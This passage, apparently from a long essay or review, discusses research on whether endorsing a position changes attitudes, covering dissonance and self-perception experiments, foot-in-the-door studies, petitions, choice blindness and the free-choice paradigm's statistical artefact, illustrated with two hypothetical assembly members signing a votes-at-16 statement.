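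He then had to wait 30 minutes, supposedly for the drug to be absorbed, and the experimenter brought up an unrelated study of opinions. In the high-choice groups, the experimenter told the student that he was free to choose whether to take part. In the low-choice groups, the experimenter told him, without offering a choice, that he would be doing a small task. Everyone had ten minutes to write the most forceful essay he could in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus. Each student then rated, from 1 to 31, how tense he felt and how far he supported such a ban.

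Among students who expected no side effects, those with a choice supported the ban more than those without, which is the usual dissonance result, and they also felt more tense. Among students who expected the pill to make them tense, having a choice made almost no difference to their attitudes. Among those who expected it to relax them, having a choice made more difference than usual, presumably because a student who felt tense despite taking a pill he expected to relax him concluded that something was bothering him a great deal.

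These results are hard to explain if the students were only inferring their attitudes from their behaviour. An observer judging whether a student supported the ban would consider the essay and whether he could have refused to write it. A side effect of a memory drug has no bearing on either. Every student agreed to write the essay, so selective refusal did not bias the results. The groups were small, however, with at most about 13 students each.

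In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Taves used real drugs. People who took a mild sedative changed their attitudes little after writing an essay against their own views, while a mild stimulant increased the change.

Some researchers suspected that the pill itself had influenced how students interpreted their feelings, because people associate pills with unpleasant experiences. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, replaced it with a less familiar source of misattribution and concluded that people change their attitudes to get rid of a negative feeling, not to reduce bodily arousal as such. Bran and Vaidis (2020), in *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, raise two further problems. First, participants in later studies also attributed their dissonance to pleasant things, such as cartoons and comedy routines, which is odd if the feeling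 is unpleasant. Second, a scale from "calm" to "tense" cannot distinguish dissonance from guilt or shame, which a person may well feel after arguing for something she thinks is wrong.

Bran and Vaidis also ran two experiments and registered their predictions in advance. In the essay experiment, which had 130 participants, those who wrote against their own views reported less pleasure than a control group. They did not report significantly more arousal, although other researchers have measured increased sweating in people writing such essays. So the evidence that these essays make people feel bad is fairly good, but it is less clear what the bad feeling is.

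### Positions near one's own and positions one rejects

By the mid-1970s it seemed unlikely that self-perception could explain everything, but people showed little sign of discomfort when they did things they already more or less agreed with. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that each theory was right about a different kind of case. They used the idea that a person has a latitude of acceptance, the range of positions she finds acceptable, and a latitude of rejection, the range she finds objectionable. If she endorses an acceptable position, she infers her attitude from having done so. If she endorses an objectionable one, she experiences dissonance and changes her attitude to relieve it.

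A woman who stands at 60 on the voting-age question might accept anything from 45 to 80 and reject anything below 30. A statement at 75 is not quite her view but is acceptable to her, so self-perception should apply. A statement at 20 should produce dissonance. The account does not cover a statement at 40, which she neither accepts nor rejects.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper tested this by letting some participants with a free choice blame any discomfort on an external stimulus, as in the pill experiment. Participants agreed to endorse a position that they either accepted or rejected. Among those who could blame the stimulus, people who had endorsed a position they rejected did not differ in attitude from people with little choice, but those who had endorsed a position they accepted still changed their attitudes more.

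This experiment is the best evidence from the period that endorsement can change attitudes in two different ways. If the external stimulus had caused a general bias, it should have affected both kinds of endorsement, but it affected only one. The experiment shows that people who endorsed positions in the acceptable range changed their attitudes without needing discomfort, but it does not show that they were observing themselves as Bem described. Their attitudes could also have changed because committing to a position led them to think of arguments for it. Greenwald had already found in 1969 that students began to weigh the arguments differently as soon as they knew which side they would have to defend.

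In 1978, Greenwald and Ronis suggested that the revised dissonance theory might be a theory older than Festinger's. In 1979, Ronis and Greenwald objected to the settlement in a comment titled "Dissonance theory revised again." Fazio, Zanna and Cooper replied that year in *On the relationship of data to theory* that neither dissonance nor self-perception could explain all the existing results alone, but the two together could.

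That is a fair defence, but the boundary between the two ranges is probably less sharp than they drew it. By Festinger's definition, a person whose position is 60 should feel at least a little dissonance after endorsing a statement at 75. Scher and Cooper's later evidence of dissonance over essays that people agreed with is also hard to reconcile with that boundary.

### Two people who sign the same text

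Suppose the assembly's statement sits at 75 on a scale of support for votes at 16. Anna, whose own view is at 60, finds the statement acceptable, while Tom is at 15 and objects to it. Both sign without being paid or having to give reasons.

| | Self-perception theory (1972) | Dissonance theory | The 1977 combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, free to refuse | Moves towards 75 | Moves little or not at all | Moves, by self-perception |
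| Tom, free to refuse | Moves little if he is sure of his opposition | Moves towards 75 | Moves, by dissonance |
| Either of them, if signing is compulsory | Does not move | Moves little or not at all | Moves little or not at all |

Anna has never thought much about the voting age. On Bem's account, she notices that she signed the statement when she could easily have refused, and concludes that she must be more in favour than she realised. She does not need to produce any arguments. She also does not need to believe that she wrote the statement, as long as she takes her signature to express her own opinion. On the dissonance account, signing hardly conflicts with anything she believes, so she has little reason to change her attitude.

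Anna's change in attitude might depend on the stakes being low. Sivacek cites an experiment in which Taylor (1975) gave people false physiological feedback about their attitudes. The feedback influenced only those who did not expect to have to act on the attitude afterwards. If Anna knew she would soon vote in a referendum on the question, she might think about the proposal itself instead of relying on having signed something.

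Tom is in the more uncomfortable position because he has signed a proposal that he dislikes. If he feels responsible for helping it along, dissonance theory predicts that he will come to dislike it less. Self-perception theory's prediction depends on the version. In the early version, Tom judges his own attitude as a stranger who saw him sign would, so he should move a long way toward supporting votes at 16. In the 1972 version, his opposition is a strong inner cue, so he should stay near 15. Whether he does may depend on whether he has his opposition in mind when he signs, an issue that Snyder and Ebbesen and Ross and Shulman did not settle.

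If the combined account is correct, Tom and Anna both change their attitudes, but for different reasons that a survey a month later could not detect. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by telling a randomly chosen half of the members that the lighting in the hall makes people tense. Members like Tom should then change their attitudes less if they were told about the lighting than if they were not, while members like Anna should change theirs equally in both groups.

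A good excuse for signing, such as a wish to compromise, weakens self-perception as well as dissonance, because an observer who knew of it would not conclude from Tom's signature that he supports votes at 16. Compulsion is the most extreme excuse. If the organisers require everyone to sign, Anna and Tom can't learn anything about themselves from signing, and they have no decision of their own to justify. They might still change their minds because they read the statement, or because the organisers also made them write arguments for it, as some students in the earlier essay experiments had to. But organisers could hardly use compulsion to protect members' opinions, because they could no longer tell from the signatures who agrees.

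## 1966 to 2020: Whether a small act of agreement changes later attitudes

Anna signed a text that she more or less agreed with, and nobody paid or pressed her to do it. If Bem was right, she should conclude that she supports votes at 16 more than she had realised. Charities and salespeople have long relied on a similar effect, called foot-in-the-door, in which agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one. Experimenters have often used a petition as the small request, but most of the experiments measured whether people complied again, for example by giving money, and few measured what they believed. Someone can do more for a cause without being any more in favour of it, so compliance alone doesn't show that signing changed their attitude.

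### The household survey and the lawn sign

The research began with two experiments that Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported in *Compliance without pressure*. In the first, a caller claiming to represent a consumers' organisation telephoned women in Palo Alto, California. One group answered eight questions about the soap they used. The caller asked a second group whether they would answer such questions, but then said the organisation was only lining up volunteers. A third group heard about the organisation but received no request. Three days later, the caller asked all three groups, and a fourth that had not been called before, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every product.

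In the second experiment, a visitor went door to door and asked people either to display a three-inch-square sign or to sign a petition. The topic was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn and showed them a photograph in which the sign hid much of a house.

| First contact | Large request | Agreed to it |
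|---|---|---|
| Eight questions about soap | Household inventory | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, which the caller then did not ask | Household inventory | 33.3% |
| Description of the organisation only | Household inventory | 27.8% |
| None | Household inventory | 22.2% |
| Small sign, safe driving | Large lawn sign | 76.0% |
| Petition, safe driving | Large lawn sign | 47.8% |
| Small sign, beautiful California | Large lawn sign | 47.6% |
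| Petition, beautiful California | Large lawn sign | 47.4% |
| None | Large lawn sign | 16.7% |

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that the percentages cover everyone who received the first request, including those who refused it. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means that 47.4% is not the rate among signers. Nobody can calculate that rate because Freedman and Fraser did not report how many people signed.

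In the telephone experiment, agreeing to answer questions seems to have had less effect than answering them, but the difference, 12 women against 19 in groups of 36, could be chance. The difference between the 12 in the group that only received the request and the 8 in the group that had no earlier call could easily be chance. Results from the group that only heard about the organisation show that a friendly first call did little by itself. The lawn-sign experiment had no such group, so some of the rise from 16.7% may have come from having had a visitor two weeks earlier.

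### Becoming the kind of person who does such things

Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who agrees to a small request may start to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing." In their examples, he might conclude that he says yes to strangers, helps good causes or acts on what he believes. Bem's self-perception theory soon explained more fully how people might reach such conclusions.

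Even the last of these examples does not require a change of opinion about the cause. A man who comes to see himself as someone who acts on his beliefs already has the beliefs. Whether a person agrees to a request can be put as a rough inequality:

she agrees if A + W > C

Here A is how much she favours the cause, W is how willing she is to do things when asked, and C is the trouble involved. A first request might raise A or W, and either would make her more likely to accept the large sign. A researcher who records only whether she accepts it cannot tell which one rose.

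The two petitions offer a rough way to separate A from W. Signing a petition about scenery can hardly have changed anyone's opinion of safe driving, yet about the same share of people agreed to the safe-driving sign after signing it (47.4%) as after signing the safe-driving petition (47.8%). If signing had made people care more about road safety, the safe-driving petition should have led to more agreement. The result therefore suggests W, although the groups had only 19 and 23 people, and the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to about 30 percentage points. Hardly anyone opposes safe driving either, so A may have had little room to rise, and a petition on a more disputed issue, such as the voting age, might work differently.

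Agreeing to display the small safe-driving sign made people much more likely to accept the large sign than signing either petition did. Perhaps they saw the large sign as a similar request. The small sign also stayed in the window for two weeks, where the household saw it every day, while the visitor took the petition away.

### How large the effect is, and when it fails

Later researchers found much smaller effects. The correlation between receiving the first request and agreeing to the second was about 0.32 for the soap questions and about 0.59 for the small safe-driving sign. In the meta-analyses of the 1980s, which combined the results of many experiments, the average correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2. If 55% of people agree after a small request and 45% agree without one, the correlation is 0.1. Beaman and colleagues concluded in 1983 that nearly half the studies had found no effect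 or an effect in the opposite direction.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, note that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. They repeated Freedman and Fraser's procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In 2003 the first request increased compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. Compliance also fell between 2003 and 2013. If hardly anyone agrees to the large request under any conditions, an experiment needs many participants to detect a difference, so the later results may partly reflect a general reluctance to help strangers. Even so, the results give organisers little reason to expect that a small favour will reliably lead to a large one.

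Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that the results vary so much because a first request sets off several processes at once. People may learn something about themselves, want to be consistent or feel committed. They may also learn what others do and conform, or feel pressured and resist. These processes add up or cancel out depending on the details.

The effect of a small first request also depends on who makes the second request and when. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new make the larger request, immediately or two days later. Participants were more likely to agree than a control group in three of the four combinations, but less likely when the same person made the larger request immediately. Presumably they felt that they had done their share and that this person was taking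 advantage. They are unlikely to have turned against the cause within a minute of helping it, which is a good reason not to treat compliance as a measure of attitude in the other three combinations either.

An outside reason for saying yes also weakens the effect. In *People in a freezer*, Dolinski (2009) cites two experiments in which the technique worked less well. Zuckerman and colleagues paid people for the first favour, and DeJong and Musilli had them do it for a disabled person, whom nearly anyone would have helped. Dolinski treats both results as serious but indirect support for self-perception.

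Refusing a request may also affect how people respond to later ones. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) telephoned some people and asked them to answer eight survey questions, which almost anyone would do, and asked others to answer fifty, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups, and people who had received no earlier call, to answer thirty. Of those who had first received the small request, 51.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those with no earlier call and 21.9% of those who had first received the large request. Self-perception theory predicts this pattern, because people also infer their attitudes from what they refuse. However, each group that had received an earlier call contained only about 30 people, so the drop after refusing could be chance. If it is real, asking Tom to sign a statement he dislikes could leave him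 less willing to help with votes at 16 than if nobody had asked him.

### Looking for the change in self-image

If people comply again because they see themselves differently, a measure of their new self-image should predict who complies. In *Does self-perception change explain the foot-in-the-door effect?*, Gorassini and Olson (1995) tested this with two experiments. Participants who received approval for a small favour rated themselves as more helpful, and those who learned that everyone else was also doing the favour rated themselves as less helpful. But these changes predicted neither the foot-in-the-door effect nor compliance in general.

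The ratings were sensitive enough to predict compliance in another way. Before the experiment began, women rated themselves as more helpful than men did, and this difference predicted who agreed to the large request. So a settled view of oneself as helpful seems to affect compliance, though perhaps a small temporary boost to that view does not. An earlier field experiment, Dillard's *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990), had also tested whether changed self-perceptions explain the effect, and whether people who do more for the first request comply more later. Dillard concluded against a strict version of Bem's theory but thought that some kind of inference about oneself remained possible.

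In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) had a stranger working with them ask participants in the laboratory to sign a petition about homelessness. Participants who were paid a dollar to sign were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they were less willing to help with a food drive. Others were told they were helpful people, and became more likely both to see themselves that way and to volunteer. Statistical tests suggested that the change in self-image accounted for the change in compliance.

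This experiment is as close as the older research comes to an assembly member signing a statement, but it differs in two ways. First, according to Dolinski, the participants also wrote a short statement to the authorities about the nature and scale of homelessness, so they produced a text of their own as well as endorsing one. Second, Burger and Caldwell measured altruism afterwards, and a person can decide that she is kind without changing her mind about what the government should do for homeless people.

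Dolinski doubts that even the change in altruism lasts. Researchers have detected it immediately after the first request but never a day or more later, when the second request usually comes. The change may have faded by then, or the questionnaire may have created it by making people think about how altruistic they were.

Dolinski also asks how one small favour could shape a person's self-image when people receive requests throughout the day. Twelve students who kept a diary of every request for four days received an average of 9.3 a day and agreed to 76% of them. Twelve others, who reported theirs by text message, received 11.8 a day and agreed to 62%. Foot-in-the-door experiments have typically left about 4.4 days between the two requests. At these rates, a participant would receive 40 or 50 other requests in that time and refuse between 10 and 20 of them. If each answer changed the participant's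 self-image, these other answers would soon outweigh the effect of the experimenter's small favour.

But the students counted requests to tell someone the time, and few people would draw conclusions about their character from that. The objection is also weaker for attitudes to a particular issue than for altruism in general. Anna will receive many other requests in the week after she signs, but probably none about the voting age, so nothing she does that week will contradict what she inferred from signing. In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk still defends the idea that changes in self-image can increase compliance, and suggests that there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies that work in different ways.

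Signing does not affect everyone in the same way. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter to the president in favour of aid for the homeless, and telephoned them a few days later about a food drive. Signing made students with a clear and stable idea of who they were more likely to help, but made those with a vaguer idea less likely to. The average effect across both groups could therefore be close to zero even if signing influenced nearly every student.

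### Ticking a box and leaving it blank

Organisers of an assembly can ask members to click "I approve", or announce that silence counts as approval. Cioffi and Garner (1996) compared these two ways of agreeing by asking students to volunteer for a university committee. Some volunteered by marking two items that said they were willing, and others by skipping two items that said they were unwilling. Both groups made the same decision, but those who had marked items held to it more strongly, and the difference remained six weeks later.

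In a second study, students volunteered for a project on sex education and AIDS. About half of those who had agreed by filling in a form turned up, compared with 17% of those who had agreed by leaving it blank. Similar proportions had volunteered either way, so the act of filling in the form seems to have raised turnout, rather than weeding out the less willing students.

Six weeks is much longer than the few days in most foot-in-the-door experiments, and the students rated their decision as well as acting on it. But the decision was about volunteering, and they could feel strongly committed to joining a committee without having changed their opinion of anything it did. Students who actively agreed also gave more types of reasons for their decision. Marking the form might have led them to think of these reasons, in which case even a bare endorsement can lead to some private justification.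 Or they might have thought of the reasons when the researchers asked for them, and found the question easier because they had done something. Cioffi and Garner also found that students who actively refused saw themselves as harder to influence, so an active "no" box might strengthen the opposition of people like Tom.

### Support that other people can see

Signing in public should commit a person more than signing in private. In Helmreich and Collins's experiment on the control of family size, for instance, students who gave their names on video changed their attitudes more when the payment was small than when it was larger. But a public gesture can lead to less later help for a cause than a private one.

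Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) studied this in *The Nature of Slacktivism*. Slacktivism is token support, such as a click or a badge, that requires almost no effort or money and that people do not follow up. Participants joined a Facebook group, accepted a poppy or signed a petition, either in public or in private. The researchers then asked them for money or time. Those who had shown their support in private helped more than those who had shown it in public. The researchers propose that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, so people feel less need to do more, while a private one leads them to consider their own values and act consistently with them.

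*Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) sets out the opposing prediction for someone who wears a ribbon in support of blood donation. If she chose freely to wear it and had no reason beyond goodwill, she should feel committed and become more likely to help at a donation event. Some studies have found this and others have not. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people from email lists to a humanitarian organisation's website. Visitors who saw a petition first were more likely to respond to a donation request than those who went straight to the request.

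Neither result shows whether the participants' opinions changed. Someone who wears a poppy in public and then gives nothing may think as highly of veterans as before, or more highly, and feel that they have already paid their respects. People who donate after signing a petition may do so because it is awkward to say no on the next page, even though their opinion hasn't changed.

### What a signed petition shows about attitudes

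A signature by itself shows only that a person was willing to sign in the circumstances in which she was asked. It is usually some evidence that she does not strongly object to the text, but it is poor evidence of how much she supports it. People at 55 and 95 on a 100-point scale of support can both sign, and so can someone at 40 who wants to end the conversation with the canvasser.

Suppose campaigners randomly choose 1,000 of 2,000 residents and ask them to sign a petition for votes at 16, and 700 sign. A month later, 300 of the 1,000 they had asked agree to hand out leaflets, compared with 200 of the 1,000 they had not. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the campaigners can conclude that their request created about 100 extra volunteers, but not that any of those volunteers now support votes at 16 more strongly. Equal numbers of volunteers would not show that opinions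 had stayed the same either, because some signers might have become more favourable but also felt that they had already done enough.

| What researchers observe | What they may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A person signs | She was willing to sign in that situation | How far she favours the proposal, and whether her view has changed |
| More people help later if researchers first asked them to sign | The first request made people readier to help | Whether they favour the cause more |
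| Signers see themselves as more altruistic than similar people who were not asked | The request changed how they see themselves | Whether their opinion of the issue changed, and for how long |
| Private ratings of the proposal, weeks later, rise more among everyone asked to sign than among others | The request changed attitudes to the proposal | Whether people moved because they signed or because they read the petition |

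Only the observation in the last row is about attitudes to the proposal, and the main foot-in-the-door experiments did not make it.

These experiments also provide little evidence about people like Tom. Most of the petitions were for causes few people oppose, such as safe driving and help for the homeless. The people who signed knew someone else had written the text, so they had no reason to believe it recorded an opinion of their own.

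## 2005 to 2016: Believing one made a choice, and liking it more afterwards

Petition signers and the students in the dissonance experiments knew the position came from someone else. In 2005 a group based mainly at Lund University in Sweden found a way to give people something they had just turned down and make them believe they had chosen it. The first experiments used photographs of faces, which made the trick easy to perform.

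### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a card trick to switch the photographs. A copy of the other face was hidden behind each photograph, so the participant picked up a picture of the woman he or she had rejected.

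Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Including every case in which they became suspicious later or mentioned something odd in the closing interview raises the detection rate to no more than 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair of faces. Those with unlimited time noticed more often, but they still immediately spotted at most 27% of the swaps, even when the two faces were quite unlike each other.

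Most people then explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons for a choice or answer that was not one's own. Some participants mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few instead praised a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn, so they had retained some trace of their original choice. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped judged the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs to be equally emotional, detailed and confident.

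Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people often make up reasons for their genuine choices too. The similarity between explanations for genuine choices and for choices people only believed they had made is consistent with this but does not establish it, because an invented reason can sound the same as a remembered one.

The method also worked on more serious questions. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes two such experiments by Hall and colleagues. In one, published in 2012, people answered a survey about moral issues then under debate in Sweden, and they detected only 50% of the reversed answers. In the other, published in 2013, the researchers influenced people's voting intentions a week before a national election.

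### Why false feedback was a new tool

False feedback means telling people that they gave an answer or made a choice when they did not. It lets researchers test whether believing that a position is one's own matters, which the older experiments could not do. One of Festinger and Carlsmith's students could tell himself that he had praised the dull tasks because the experimenter asked him to. A person given the wrong photograph as her choice cannot explain it that way, because as far as she knows nobody asked her to prefer that face.

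False feedback also avoids the problem of selective refusal, which made Helmreich and Collins's results harder to interpret. A swapped photograph gives participants nothing to decline. But they can notice the swap, and those with the strongest preferences may notice most often. Excluding everyone who noticed could leave researchers with the people who cared least, so the safest analysis includes every participant.

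It is also unlikely that many participants noticed the swap and politely played along. Johansson and colleagues cite a then unpublished experiment that recorded people's eyes during a computerised version of the task. Participants' pupils widened when they reported a swap, as pupils do when people are surprised, but not when they reported nothing.

The same finding leads Johansson and colleagues to favour self-perception theory over dissonance theory, although they say more experiments are needed to settle the matter. People who miss a swap show no sign of conflict, so it is hard to see what discomfort they would need to relieve.

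### Brehm's free-choice experiment

To show that people come to like what they believe they chose, the researchers also had to deal with a problem in half a century of work on ordinary choices. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household objects, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate the objects again. The chosen object tended to go up and the rejected one to go down. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives:

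spread = (chosen item's second rating − its first rating) − (rejected item's second rating − its first rating)

Festinger explained this change in liking by dissonance. A person who chooses between two good things gives up the good features of the one she rejects and accepts the faults of the one she picks. This causes discomfort, which she can relieve by revising her opinion of both. The effect should be larger when the choice is hard, and researchers usually found that it was. Others repeated the experiment with amnesic patients, small children and capuchin monkeys.

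In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the spread can be positive even if nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose that Lena likes poster A at 6 on a ten-point scale and poster B at 8, and that these likings never change. Her ratings are a little noisy, so each one is equally likely to be a point too low, exactly right or a point too high. On the first occasion she happens to rate A a point too high and B a point too low, which gives both of them a 7. A researcher sees a tie and asks her to choose. She takes B, because she likes it more. When she rates the posters again, A will get 6 on average and B will get 8:

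spread = (8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2

Lena liked B more all along, so the spread of 2 does not reflect a change of mind, though it looks like one. Suppose 100 people rate both posters at 7. Half are like Lena, and the other half have the opposite preference.

| | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Poster A, all 100 people | 7 | 7 |
| Poster B, all 100 people | 7 | 7 |
| Whichever poster each person chose | 7 | 8 |
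| Whichever poster each person rejected | 7 | 6 |

Neither poster becomes more popular. The spread appears only when the researcher sorts the ratings by what each person chose, because the choice reveals which of the two first ratings was too low. This is a relative of regression to the mean. If people choose the poster they really prefer with probability p, the spread is 2 when they do and −2 when they don't, so on average it is

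2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

That comes to 2 for people who always choose what they prefer, 1.2 for people who do so 80% of the time, and 0 for people who choose at random.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The researchers expected 50% to take the rejected sticker the second time if the first choice had no effect, but only 37% did. However, a child who picks sticker A over B probably ranks the three stickers in one of three orders: ABC, ACB or CAB. B comes before C only in the first. If all orders of preference were equally common to begin with, about a third of the children should take B over C even if rejecting B changed nothing.

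The artefact can even reproduce the finer predictions of dissonance theory. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated thousands of experiments on artificial participants with fixed preferences. Hard choices produced a large spread, but easy ones produced almost none, because when someone has rated one item far above the other, her choice adds little to what the researcher already knew.

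Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the artefact always makes the spread positive if ratings are unbiased but imperfect and preferences at least partly guide choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the artefact can sometimes make the spread negative even under these conditions. Chen and Risen's claim does hold if the first two ratings are equal, as they were for Lena's posters. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed, but they think decades of consistently positive results probably reflect a real effect as well.

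To test how much of the spread came from choosing, Chen and Risen had people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some chose after the first ranking and others after the second. A spread appeared even among those who had not yet chosen. According to Izuma and Murayama, the spread was not detectably larger among those who chose before the second ranking in one experiment. In a second experiment, which made the choice more important, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

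### Choosing without seeing the options

The artefact disappears if people choose at random, as the formula shows. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, used this to test whether choosing has an effect of its own. Their 21 participants rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to go there. The experimenters then told them that the study was about subliminal decisions, and that two of the names would appear on the screen for two milliseconds, too briefly to see. Only meaningless strings of symbols actually appeared. After participants pressed a button for left or right, the computer showed them two destinations, with a star above the one they had supposedly picked.

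Afterwards they rated these supposed choices higher than before (p < 0.03), while their ratings of the rejected destinations did not change. Ratings also did not change in two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, where the computer openly made the choice. One of these groups also saw the symbols, because strings of symbols often stand in for swear words and might have added emotional force to the choices.

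Participants in this experiment gave no reasons, so the result suggests that merely believing one has chosen something can make one like it more. But the effect was small. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences*, Sharot says it was much smaller than the effect researchers usually see when people know their options. Izuma and Murayama count it as significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction.

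The cover story may also have mattered, because a participant who believed that part of her mind had read the names had some reason to treat her button press as a clue to her own taste. Sharot and colleagues suggest that people who flip a coin to make a decision may also grow fonder of the result. If participants were learning about themselves from the button press, a coin flip should increase liking no more than the computer's choice did, since nobody thinks a coin flip reflects their taste.

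Later evidence suggests that choosing does change preferences, at least in many settings. Izuma and Murayama combined the four studies that had dealt with the artefact by then and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of free-choice experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies of 2,191 people. They estimated an effect of 0.40 and found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated it.

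*Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), however, reports a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions involving risk, in which merely choosing had no detectable effect on preferences. In *Where do our preferences come from?*, Voigt (2022) still described whether past choices alone can change preferences as highly debated.

### A reversed choice and the choices that followed

Critics of the blind experiments objected that pressing a button without seeing the options is hardly a choice. In the 2013 experiments with swapped faces, people compared two options and preferred one. Forty participants chose between the faces in 15 pairs of photographs and explained six of their choices. In three of those six, they received the face they had rejected. They rated the face in their hand from 1 to 10, and then the other one. They then chose again from all the pairs, with no swaps, and finally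 rated each face separately in random order.

| | Choice left alone | Choice swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First rating: original choice minus rejected face | +1.49 | −0.35 |
| Picked the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Final rating: original choice minus rejected face | +1.2 | +0.2 |

These figures include the swaps that people noticed, about a third of the total. People chose their original face again 82.5% of the time when they had noticed the swap, but only 43.8% of the time when they had not, so those who missed it chose the face they had first rejected more often than not. By the final rating, most of the effect came from people liking the rejected face more, and their ratings of the original choice had hardly dropped.

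Chen and Risen's objection does not undermine this result. The experimenter swapped half of the six explained pairs, regardless of what the participant preferred, so whether someone received the left or the right face was unrelated to which one she liked. When Johansson and colleagues compared the final ratings, people who had received the left face as their supposed choice favoured it by 0.9 points on average, while those who had received the right face favoured the right one by 0.1. The two groups differed by 0.73 standard deviations, well above the 0.26 from the early studies that avoided the artefact.

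People also tend to like things more after seeing them for longer, and in a swapped trial they spend extra time looking at the rejected face. A second experiment, with another 40 people, tested whether this extra exposure explained the effect. Half went through the usual procedure, but without any ratings between the two rounds of choices. They repeated their choice for 83.3% of the unswapped pairs and about 62% of the swapped ones. The others held a photograph for ten seconds, sometimes the one they had rejected, and the experimenter did not hide which one it was. After holding the rejected face, they still repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time.

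Looking at a face for longer therefore seems to explain at most part of the effect. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference between 62% and 78% was only just significant, and the test treated every trial as independent even though each person contributed three trials to each percentage.

Everyone who received a swapped face in these experiments also had to explain the choice. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of believing one had chosen the face from the effect of giving reasons for it. Because both rounds and all the ratings took place in one session, they also could not tell whether the new preference would last beyond it.

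### Two weeks later and three years later

In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate holiday destinations again two and a half to three years after choosing between them. When people had chosen between two destinations they had rated equally, they still rated the chosen one higher than they had at first. These participants had seen the options and chosen freely, although some later papers describe the study as a follow-up to the blind choices.

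Such a lasting effect would be remarkable for a hypothetical choice that took a few seconds. But the artefact could return, because real choices reveal preferences people already had. To control for it, the researchers asked a comparison group to make their own choices only at the end of the study, about three years after the first ratings. Of the 39 people whose first-session ratings the researchers analysed, only 18 came back, nine in each group. Izuma and Murayama also doubt that choices made so much later reflect people's initial preferences as well as early choices do. If they don't, the comparison removes too little of the artefact. They add that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference between the groups for the immediate ratings but not for the delayed ones.

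The immediate ratings might also have helped the change to last. Sharot and colleagues note that people may have remembered, consciously or not, the rating they gave a destination just after choosing it, and repeated it years later.

For swapped choices, the best evidence from this period points the other way. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes a computerised choice blindness experiment with 32 people in Singapore. Each person chose one face from each of 20 pairs. For five pairs, they then saw their chosen face again and typed an explanation of their choice. For another five, they did the same, but the face shown as their choice was the one they had rejected. They did nothing further with the other ten pairs. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately. An average of 16 days after that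 (range 9 to 29), 25 of them rated the faces again online.

The table gives their average preference for the face they had originally chosen over the other one, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings.

| | Minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their own choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After a few minutes, the swap had weakened people's preference for the face they had really chosen. Two weeks later, the three conditions no longer differed measurably, and the extra preference among people who had explained their own choice in writing had also disappeared. With only 25 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the pattern changed significantly between the two days (p = 0.001), so most of the effect does seem to have faded.

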